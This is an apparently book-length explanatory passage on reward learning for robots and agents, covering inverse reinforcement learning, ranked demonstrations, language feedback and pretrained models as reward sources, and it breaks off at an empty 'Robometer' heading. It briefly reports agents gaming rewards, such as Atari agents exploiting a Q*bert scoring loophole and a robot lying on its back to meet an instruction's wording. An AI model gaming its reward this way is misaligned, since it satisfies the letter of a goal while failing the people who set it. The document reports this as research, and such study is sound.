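Systematic errors do more harm than random slips, which the Boltzmann formula allows for. Suppose someone can sit down now, which they value at 1, or spend five steps putting the cup away, for a reward of 10 on the fifth step. They are impatient, with γ = 0.5, so putting the cup away is worth 0.5⁴ × 10 = 0.63 to them, and they sit. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.9 values putting the cup away at 6.56, so it infers that sitting down is worth at least that much. A patient robot with the person's true reward would put the cup away, but with the inferred reward it sits down too. More demonstrations would only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong reward.

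Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for three standard models of the expert: optimal, Boltzmann-rational, and a maximum-entropy version that allows for uncertain outcomes. For each model, they derive exactly how a real person's behaviour may differ from it before the inferred reward becomes faulty. In their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they examine how the inferred reward degrades when the observed policy is slightly off or the model has the wrong parameters, such as the discount factor in the example. They expect every realistic model of human behaviour to have some such errors.

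### When a reward is better than a copy

If the inferred reward is so uncertain, a designer might prefer behavioural cloning, which needs no reward. But a cloned policy contains only the expert's actions, not the reasons for them. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested what happens when those actions stop working.

Their method, AIRL, works like GAIL, except that its classifier, which here estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, must have the form

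D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s. It is already known, so the network only has to learn g and h. The part with h has the form of a shaping term, so it can absorb any shaping and leave the reward in g. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the expert's true reward plus a constant if that reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the states are sufficiently connected. Without this split, f becomes the advantage of the expert's actions, which only rewards the agent for copying them.

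In one test, an agent learned to reach a target in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the only way round was on the right. A new agent trained with AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the target. Agents trained with rewards that could also depend on the action still headed for the blocked path.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained in the damaged body on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned in the healthy body didn't move forward and scored −58.8. Only the AIRL agent had the advantage of practising in the damaged body, but a copied policy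 doesn't include a reward that could be used to retrain it there.

When the robot and its environment stayed the same, inferring the reward brought no clear benefit. With 50 demonstrations per task, GAIL scored 1,359 to AIRL's 1,239 on the healthy four-legged robot, and 1,643 to AIRL's 1,840 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. AIRL's HalfCheetah score fell to 892 when its reward could depend only on the state, so the restriction that helps with transfer can lower performance elsewhere.

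An inferred reward is therefore most useful if the robot's body or surroundings will change and the robot can practise in the new conditions. If the conditions will stay the same and the demonstrations cover them well, cloning is simpler and requires no practice.

### Can the agent outdo its demonstrator?

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) write in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a critical flaw of IRL is that it can't significantly outperform the demonstrator. They explain that IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a poor demonstration leads to a poor agent.

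This claim is too strong when the mistakes are random. In the original yard, an agent that maximises the reward inferred by maximum-entropy IRL never walks through the mud, so it does better than the person by the person's own standard. But if someone fails in the same way every time, as a novice at a video game might, IRL will treat the failure as part of the goal.

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) adds a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Suppose three people cross a yard with five, three and one muddy steps, and a judge ranks them in that order. A reward that explains the ranking penalises each muddy step, so it scores a crossing with no muddy steps higher still, even though nobody has shown one.

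T-REX fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher returns. It needs only the screen images, not the demonstrator's actions. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, which gives 66 pairs. They cut most of these into thousands of pairs of short clips to give the neural network enough to learn from. They also hid the on-screen game score.

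The ranking still takes extra information. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produces one automatically:

1. It clones the demonstrator's policy.
2. It runs the clone with different amounts of noise, replacing anything from 2% to 100% of its actions with random ones in the Atari tests.
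3. It ranks the recordings by noise, with the least noisy as the best.
4. It fits a reward to this ranking with T-REX and trains an agent on it.

The two methods started from different demonstrations. The agents' scores are averages for the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX agent | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
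| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in seven tasks across these games and two simulated robot tasks, but not in Pong. The huge scores in Q\*bert are not good evidence that the methods inferred the demonstrator's intentions. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole for almost unlimited points. The T-REX agent found a repeatable trick that appeared in no demonstration, even though its learned reward predicted the true score poorly.

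T-REX's rankings in these tests came from the true game score. Brown and colleagues also used rankings from online workers, who ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. With those rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. With demonstrations by human novices, again ranked by the true score, it clearly beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

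The D-REX paper also proves that the agent will outperform the demonstrator if the gap between the demonstrator's return and the best possible return is larger than the combined effect of errors in the learned reward and in the agent's training. If the reward is wrong by at most 0.01 in any state and γ is 0.99, the reward errors alone can add up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 2. A better demonstrator leaves a smaller gap, so the guarantee then requires a more accurate reward.

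D-REX also replaces the judge's ranking with the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes their behaviour worse. This rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped reward, under which the noisiest recordings would be the best. The assumption held up well in the games and robot tasks that Brown and colleagues tried, where performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that the assumption may fail in more complex tasks and that D-REX isn't designed for demonstrations from people with different levels of skill. It also points out that both methods fix the reward before the agent starts to practise, so the agent may reach situations that no demonstration covered, where the reward can be wrong.

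## How can a system learn to turn sentences into rewards?

However often someone takes the dry, shaded route across the yard, their trips can't show whether they dislike mud or like shade. The sentence "I can't stand mud" settles it, provided the robot knows what "mud" refers to. Linking words to situations, actions or features is called grounding. A system can learn it from paired data, meaning sentences together with the behaviour or scenes they describe. (Large pretrained models can sometimes do without pairs collected for the task.)

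### Instructions, descriptions and comments

| Sentence | Kind | Information about the reward | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup in the dishwasher." | Instruction | A cup in the dishwasher earns more than a cup elsewhere | How bad a breakage is |
| "Broken cups are bad." | Description | The weight on "cup broken" is negative, in any kitchen | What to do now |
| "Good job." | Comment on behaviour just seen | The features of that behaviour add up to something positive | Which of them the person liked |

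Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, treat an instruction as part of a policy, since it names an action for situations where that action is available. A description gives the weight of one feature. Which is more useful depends on how many choices, H, the listener will make alone after hearing it. The average reward per choice is

U = (1/H)·U_now + (1 − 1/H)·U_later

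Suppose an instruction earns the listener 2 points now and an average of 0.3 in each later situation, while a description earns 1.5 now and an average of 1 later. The instruction is better if the listener makes only one choice, but over four choices the description is better, averaging 1.13 points per choice to the instruction's 0.73.

People seem to sense this. Sumers and colleagues asked 99 people to guide tourists picking mushrooms, whose value depended on their colour and pattern. The guides chose their advice from menus. They favoured instructions when a tourist would visit only the patch on the screen, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to unknown patches.

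### LEARN

LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) uses instructions to speed up learning on a task that already has a sparse reward. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney tested it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent received an instruction, such as "go to the left and then go down the ladder", and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal position and 0 otherwise.

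For the paired data, the researchers cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write instructions for each clip. After they discarded useless answers such as "Good game!", 6,870 instructions remained, many with spelling mistakes.

The network takes as input the sentence and a list of how often each of the game's 18 actions occurred in the clip, but not the clip itself. It outputs the probability p that the two are related. Goyal and colleagues made unrelated pairs by matching a sentence with the action frequencies from the wrong clip or with random frequencies, and had 160,000 training pairs in all. The loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a related pair and −ln(1 − p) for an unrelated one. For a related pair, the loss is 0.22 if p = 0.8 and 1.61 if p = 0.2.

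During practice, the network compares the instruction with all the agent's actions so far in the attempt. The potential is φ = p − (1 − p), and each step adds a reward of γ·φ(now) − φ(before). If a step to the left raises p from 0.6 to 0.7, φ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with γ = 0.99 the added reward is 0.196. Because this is potential-based shaping, misreading a sentence can slow the agent's learning but can't change which policy is best.

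Goyal and colleagues collected three new descriptions for each of 15 tasks. In 500,000 steps, agents with language succeeded 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times without it. That is 69% more, although the paper reports 60%. Agents learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and more slowly on one, which involved jumping. The network had trouble with "jump", probably because people use the same word for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right.

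Action frequencies also leave out the order of events and everything on the screen, so LEARN can't distinguish an agent avoiding a skull from one running into it. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extends LEARN and reports more successes on average over 15 tasks from the same game.

### AGILE

With LEARN, someone still has to program the reward for reaching the goal. AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) learns the whole reward from examples of completed instructions. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) paired each instruction c with a goal state g, an image of the world after the instruction has been carried out. The examples don't show the steps that lead to the goal state.

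The reward model D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s fulfils instruction c. It learns while the agent practises, by minimising

loss = −ln D(c, g) − ln(1 − D(c, s))

where s is a state that the agent reached while attempting c. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever D is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This resembles GAIL, except that the model also reads an instruction and ignores actions.

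The second term treats everything the agent does as a failure, which becomes a problem once the agent starts to succeed. If D correctly gives a finished job 0.9, the term adds 2.3 to the loss, whereas wrongly giving it 0.1 would add only 0.1. Training would therefore make a good reward model worse. To avoid this, Bahdanau and colleagues discarded the 75% of the agent's states that the model rated highest and used only the rest as failures.

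The AGILE experiments used a 5 by 5 grid with coloured blocks. A program generated 990 instructions in a simple formal language, with meanings such as "put a red circle north of a blue square". The agent succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. When a tenth of the instructions were held back from training, it did as well on those as on the rest. The held-back instructions recombined familiar colours, shapes and relations, so this test didn't involve new words. Training also took a lot of data for such a small world. The success rate was about 60% with 8,000 examples, and the best results required about 130,000.

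In a second test, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line or a circle. Nobody wrote a reward function for this, and the researchers judged 200 attempts by eye. After training on 100,000 examples, the agent got 92% right when only the four blocks it needed were present, but 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

The researchers could also use the reward model to retrain an agent. When they made red squares immovable, the agent's success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further practice with the old reward model raised it to 69%.

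### Language-conditioned IRL

If the paired data consists of commands and demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning can supply the reward. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained one neural network, r(o, a, command), on many tasks at once, where o is what the agent sees and a is its action. They used maximum-entropy IRL, adapted to a neural network:

gradient = Σ (visits in the demonstrations − visits the model expects)·∇r(o, a, command)

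The sum is over all states and actions. All tasks use the same network, so what it learns about "cup" in one house can carry over to another.

The tasks took place in simulated houses. Commands had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", and the agent saw four small images in which every object was already labelled by type. There were 1,004 training tasks, each with ten demonstrations computed by a planner, so no person wrote a sentence or demonstrated anything. The success rates were:

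| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| GAIL | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Language-conditioned IRL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Network fitted to the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

A reward for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to recognise a fruit bowl, and the agent can then work out the route itself, whereas a cloned policy has to plan a route through a house it has never seen.

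The results in the three reward-based rows assume a planner that knows the whole house. When an agent had to learn the route by trial and error, language-conditioned IRL succeeded in only 8.0% of tasks in new houses. The network fitted to the true reward succeeded in only 9.2%, so much of the difficulty was finding the goal at all. When Fu and colleagues added shaping rewards computed from the map, success rose to 14.9% for language-conditioned IRL and 57.5% for the network fitted to the true reward. The remaining gap suggests a fault in the inferred reward, which Fu and colleagues describe as noisy. It also often rewarded the agent for bringing an object to the right place without putting it down.

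Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, expanded their paired data by generating new goals for recorded trajectories. Their method beat several others by a wide margin on a dataset of indoor navigation instructions. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes more recent reward models that learn from large collections of robot recordings. One of them, RoboReward, predicts how far a task has progressed, and another, ReWiND, creates examples of failure by playing recordings backwards.

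### Turning comments into weights

People who can choose their own words give few commands. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. A teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, sent the learner messages after each of ten rounds. The messages included praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and statements of what the learner should have done in only 6%.

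Their method splits each message into a sentiment, ζ, a number for how positive it is, and a list of features, f, that it refers to. Standard software supplies the sentiment. The features depend on the kind of message:

- "Good job" refers to the features of what the robot just did.
- "Top left would have been better" refers to the features of that alternative.
- "I think Yellow is bad" refers to the feature it names.

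The method then assumes that ζ = w·f plus some random noise, where w contains the person's weights, and estimates w by linear regression.

Suppose the kitchen robot delivers a cup at a run, and the person says "Good job", which has a sentiment of 3. Delivery and running share the credit equally, so f = (0.5, 0.5). The regression starts from a prior in which each weight is probably near zero, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and it assumes a noise variance of 0.5. After this comment, both weights are 2.9, so the robot would learn that running is good.

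The person then says "I don't like running", with a sentiment of −4 and f = (0, 1). Without the prior, the two comments give two equations:

0.5·w_delivery + 0.5·w_running = 3

w_running = −4

The solution is a weight of 10 for delivery and −4 for running, but the prior pulls these towards zero, to 9.0 and −3.7. The second comment tripled the weight for delivery without mentioning it, because if the person dislikes running, the earlier praise must have been for the delivery.

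Sumers and colleagues did much of the grounding by hand. They labelled 685 messages to train a classifier to identify the kind of message, and wrote lists of synonyms for the colours and shapes. They compared this method with a neural network that learned to predict the weights directly from the messages and the robot's behaviour. They also tried a "pragmatic" version of the regression, which assumes that someone who names a feature without judging it, as in "pink circles", probably likes it, and that features nobody mentions probably matter little.

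In live games with 148 new people, the plain regression earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score, had earned 44.3%.

### What a choice of words reveals

Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" has picked a flight, but has also shown that the airline matters to them. If that flight is also the most expensive, a method that looks only at the choice can't tell whether the person likes JetBlue or high prices. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, therefore model the probability of a sentence as a mixture:

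P(sentence | reward) = α·P_action + (1 − α)·P_reward

P_action is the probability that the person would use this sentence to get the option they want now. P_reward is the probability that they would use it to describe their general preferences.

Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to the person liking JetBlue and 50% to them liking expensive flights. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" refer to the same flight, so P_action is 0.5 for each phrase, whichever preference the person has. Let P_reward for "the JetBlue flight" be 0.9 if the person likes JetBlue and 0.1 if they like expensive flights. With α = 0.5, the mixtures are 0.7 and 0.3, so hearing "the JetBlue flight" raises the probability that the person likes JetBlue from 50% to 70%.

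Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one person was assigned preferences over eight flight features and told another which flight to book. They then tested how often an inferred reward picked the right flight from three new ones. Using both parts of the formula gave 59.1% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for P_reward alone, 52.8% for P_action alone and 33% for guessing. Most of the benefit therefore came from P_reward, which treats the words as a description of preferences. The choices added more as messages accumulated, because people kept mentioning the same few features while each new choice depended on all eight.

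In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues similarly inferred the preferences that would have made a guide's statement the most helpful thing to say. Their algorithm also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking. It earned 0.94 points per choice in future patches, compared with 0.79 for an algorithm that took the advice literally.

### "Move farther from the stove"

A comment such as "move farther from the stove" carries more information than a comparison because it identifies what to change. The person also has to watch only one clip. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) turn such comments into rewards in two stages.

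The first stage learns what the comments mean. One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a pretrained language model turns a sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. For trajectories A and B and a sentence describing how B differs from A, training minimises

loss = −ln σ(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This makes the sentence point in the direction of the change it describes. The sentences in this stage don't express anyone's preferences.

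The second stage learns what a particular person wants. When they comment on a trajectory, the algorithm adds ψ to φ to get an imaginary improved trajectory, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two comparisons. The person should prefer the improved trajectory to the original. They should also prefer it to the trajectories that other comments would have produced, because they chose to mention this problem and not another. If the reward were a weighted sum of distance from the stove and speed, the algorithm would infer from the first comparison that the weight on distance is positive, and from the second that it is larger than the weight on speed. The second inference fails if people mention whatever is easiest to put into words.

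Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. The first stage had used 192 recorded movements and 297 sentences written with a language model's help. Each person gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons, and after every five they rated the movement that the learned reward ranked highest. These ratings were significantly better overall with comments, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth comment. In a survey afterwards, people scored the language method 23.9% higher on average. Each comment, including the typing, took 11.3% less time than a comparison. Still, eight of the ten people found comparisons convenient, but only six found comments convenient. The method can't handle comments about objects missing from the first stage.

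### Comparisons with reasons

People can also make a comparison more informative by explaining their choice. Suppose someone always prefers clips in which a robot picks up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box is always red. A reward model can fit every choice using colour alone, and will then rank clips wrongly when the larger box is blue.

ReCouPLe, from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), uses a written reason, such as "the cube is larger", to rule out the wrong explanation. A language model turns the reason into a direction ψ, and the algorithm splits each clip's representation φ into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

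φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is φ·θ, where θ represents the task description, so it splits into r∥ and r⊥ in the same way. One term of the loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to r∥ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. A second term, (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both clips. A third term stops the model from putting the whole reward into r∥.

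For example, suppose the first number in φ measures size and the second measures redness, and φ is (3, 2) for the preferred clip and (1, 0) for the other. If ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.5, 0.5), then r∥ is 1.5 for the preferred clip and 0.5 for the other, while r⊥ is 1 and 0. At this point colour accounts for half of the difference in reward between the clips, and training shrinks colour's contribution towards zero.

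Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated tasks with two cubes, where the larger cube was always red in one task and always blue in another. They then tested the models with the colours swapped. On the task of picking up the larger cube, ReCouPLe ranked 82% of new pairs correctly, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task's comparisons alone and 60% for one trained on comparisons from both tasks. A simpler method that also used the reasons ranked 62% correctly. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, ReCouPLe still ranked 78% correctly. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons, and every reason was true. People may misjudge why they prefer something or give only part of the reason.

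In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare two trajectories on several criteria, which they can name in their own words, and a single reward model takes the criterion's name as an input. Other recent methods add language to demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses repeated corrections to specify which features the reward should depend on. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of the state are relevant to the instruction, then penalises a reward that changes with the other parts. In the yard example, "watch out for the mud" would rule out shade as the explanation. *Masked IRL* also uses the demonstration to clarify an instruction that is too vague on its own.

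## Can a pretrained model supply the reward from an instruction alone?

LEARN needed 6,870 instructions, all about one Atari game, before it could reward an agent for following "go down the ladder". Large pretrained models have already learned what a ladder is from text and captioned images, so since 2023 researchers have tried to get rewards from them with little more than a sentence from the user. A language model can judge a written account of what the agent did, or write the reward function as a program. A vision-language model can score how well a picture of the scene matches the sentence, or pick the better of two pictures.

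### A language model as judge

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 in place of a reward function. After each of the agent's attempts, a program assembles a text with four parts:

- a description of the task
- what the user wants, as a description or a few examples
- an account of what the agent did
- the question of whether this is what the user wanted

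GPT-3 answers yes or no, a second program turns the answer into 1 or 0, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses that number as the reward.

In the hardest test, an agent bargained with a partner over books, hats and balls, and the user wanted it to negotiate in a particular style. For example, a "stubborn" agent should keep making the same proposal, and a "versatile" one should never repeat itself. GPT-3 was given three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation, but no definition of the style. It then judged 90% of the agent's negotiations correctly. A conventional model trained on the same three samples managed 50% and would have needed hundreds more to match GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's answers negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, compared with 33% for agents trained on the conventional model's answers and 84% for those trained on the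 true definition.

Kwon and colleagues tested a description alone, without labelled samples, only on small two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-3 had to name the outcomes that met a described goal, such as equal payoffs for both players. It answered without a mistake 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the question didn't mention the goal. For most goals, accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled which payoffs belonged to which moves. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included these games with their usual payoffs.

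Ten people also each chose a bargaining style, such as "polite", and labelled three samples. They rated agents trained on these labels 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, and agents trained on the opposite labels 1.6. The labels clearly affected the agents' behaviour, but agents trained on opposite labels are a weak baseline.

### A language model as programmer

Asking a language model about every attempt is slow, and a yes or no at the end is a sparse reward. A program can give a reward on every step, and it costs almost nothing to run. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write such programs and improve them by trial and error:

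1. GPT-4 receives the task in words and the simulator's source code, without any reward function.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. An agent trains on each one that runs, and a separate measure of success, F, scores the trained agents.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a log of how F and each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

The search runs five times from scratch, with five rounds each time, so one task takes 400 programs and up to 400 training runs. This is practical only in a very fast simulator.

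Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with reward functions written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's did as well or better on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%), as measured by F, which the search had also used to pick its programs. When they gave GPT-4 only F, without the detailed log, the average score on the nine tasks where they tried this fell by 28.6%.

Most of the programs had little in common with the human ones, and a few gave high rewards where the experts gave low ones and still worked better. Such code can be hard to check by reading. One program that Ma and colleagues print as an example, for a hand that turns an object, subtracts a penalty when the object spins faster than 0.5. The penalty is

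exp(−5·(speed − 0.5))

The term is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.007 at 1.5, so it penalizes slow spinning more than fast spinning, presumably the reverse of what a speed penalty is for. Eureka's search can tolerate a mistake like this because it selects programs by how well the agents trained on them perform.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes one reward program from the instruction and a compact description of the robot and the objects. The method uses no success measure to select programs. The system runs the program and returns any error messages to GPT-4, and this feedback cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. After training, a user watches a video of the agent and comments on it, and GPT-4 revises the code.

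Without any comments, the rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 simulated robot-arm tasks. The comments helped where the first attempt failed or the instruction was ambiguous. A four-legged robot told to lie down did so on its back, and a one-sentence comment about its body's orientation corrected this. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100%, but only when GPT-4 had started with an expert's program for another task as an example. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, though they looked only at the videos and learning curves.

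### Matching a picture to a sentence

Programs like these need to know where every object is. A simulator has that information, but a robot's camera supplies only images. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore computed the reward from images with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, x, and a sentence into a list of the same length, g, so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

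R = g·x / (‖g‖·‖x‖)

Suppose the model turns the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" into the list (0.6, 0.8), although real lists are much longer. A picture encoded as (0.8, 0.6) then gives a reward of 0.96, and one encoded as (1, 0) gives 0.6. The agent receives this reward at every step, so it learns to get into the pose and stay there.

Given one sentence describing each task, a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits. One of the researchers judged that it held each pose for at least half the time in all 100 attempts. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

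Much of a picture has nothing to do with the task. To filter this out, they tried adding a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot". With every list scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

R = 1 − ½·‖α·p + (1 − α)·x − g‖²

where p is the point closest to x on the line through the two sentences. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine. At α = 1, only the position along the line counts, which is the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". Intermediate values brought the reward closer to human labels of kneeling, especially for smaller versions of CLIP, but the largest version learned to kneel without this correction.

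### Comparing two pictures

Like people, vision-language models seem to find comparing easier than scoring. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced the person in Christiano and colleagues' method with such a model:

1. The agent practises, and the system stores pictures of what happens.
2. The system draws random pairs of pictures and asks the model to describe how well each one achieves the goal.
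3. It then asks which picture is better, and drops the pair if the model sees no difference.
4. It fits a reward model to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, recomputes the rewards for all stored experience, and returns to the first step.

The seven simulated tasks included opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. The method beat every alternative that also used only pictures and a sentence, including CLIP, which solved only the easiest task. It also beat a version in which the same vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, nearly all those scores were probably 0, so the reward model fitted to them learned to predict 0 for everything.

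Wang and colleagues also trained agents on error-free comparisons computed from each task's hand-written reward, as an upper limit for their method. Their method matched these agents on six of the seven tasks, and on one it did better. In that task, the robot had to sweep a cube into a hole, and the hand-written reward also gave points for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

The model made many mistakes, mostly when choosing between pictures that showed nearly equal progress. These mistakes do less damage than mistakes about very different pictures, and on every task the model was right more often than wrong.

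### Has the handwork only moved?

A sceptic can answer that people still write the hard part, just in a different place. The benchmarks' designers supplied Eureka's fitness function F, experts wrote Text2Reward's descriptions of the objects, and Kwon and colleagues wrote new programs for each task to turn the agent's behaviour into text and GPT-3's answers into numbers.

The picture-based methods also needed preparation. In the standard humanoid simulator, a humanoid trained with CLIP's reward knelt in only 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and surfaces raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. For three of their tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the pictures so that the model would attend to the object. Their sweeping instruction, "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole", is already close to a reward function. *Policy Learning from Large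 Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) criticises image-matching rewards in general as noisy and heavily dependent on the wording and on how much the scene resembles the model's training data.

The best defense of Eureka is that F is much easier to write than a reward an agent can learn from. On 20 of the 29 tasks, F is 1 for success and 0 for failure. GPT-4 adds the shaping, which many participants got wrong in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water study. But F can leave out things that people care about. Ma and colleagues also taught a simulated humanoid to run without F, by giving GPT-4 a person's written comments after each round. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this agent to the one selected using F. It ran a little slower, but its gait was steadier.

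Some of the preparation happens only once. Rocamonde and colleagues changed the humanoid simulator's colours and camera once, then tried eight tasks, describing each in one sentence. Wang and colleagues used the same questions for all their tasks and changed only the goal. Reusing this preparation may save a designer a lot of work, but only if they want many behaviours.

A larger model may also need less preparation. Rocamonde and colleagues tried four versions of CLIP, and the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest. The success rate with the other three was 0%. The researchers expected future models to remove most of the remaining failures. That had not fully happened by January 2026, when *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels. Even the leading general-purpose models were far from fully accurate, and their accuracy varied with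 the robot and the scene. A much smaller model, trained specifically to judge robots, was the most accurate overall.

However, no model can recover what the instruction leaves out. A pretrained model has to fill gaps, such as how bad it is to break a cup, with what people usually want. That will often be right for cups. It's less reliable when the user wants something unusual, or when the agent satisfies the instruction's wording in a way nobody thought to exclude, like the robot on its back.

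### ReWiND

Since 2025, much of the work has gone into training a single reward model for many tasks and robots. The model receives a video and an instruction and estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, took the training labels from the clock. In a demonstration with T frames, frame t counts as t/T of the way to the goal, so nobody has to label anything. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the correct answer is 0 throughout. For an instruction z, training minimises

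loss = Σ (R(frames 1 to t, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(frames 1 to t of another task, z)²

A model trained only on successes may score failures highly, which is a problem because an agent that is still learning mostly fails. Zhang and colleagues create examples of failure by playing part of a demonstration backwards. For example, if a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup stops at frame 7 and runs back through frames 6, 5 and 4, the robot seems to drop the cup, and the correct scores for those four frames are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

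The model could also predict progress by counting frames instead of judging what they show, so Zhang and colleagues mark only the first frame's position in the sequence. When they marked every frame, predicted progress rose more steadily on new successful demonstrations, but the model became worse at ranking failures, near-successes and successes.

The training data included about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workplace, and about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many robots. On eight simulated tasks without demonstrations, agents reached a typical success rate of 79%, about twice the rate with the best rival reward model. The researchers had picked tasks on which the robot's starting policy already behaved reasonably.

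On a real robot with two small arms, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, compared with a rise from 8% to 10% with the rival model. Two of the tasks were in the training data, and the other three added clutter, a new arrangement of objects or an unfamiliar description. A person had to reset the scene after each attempt and signal when the robot had succeeded.

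### Robometer

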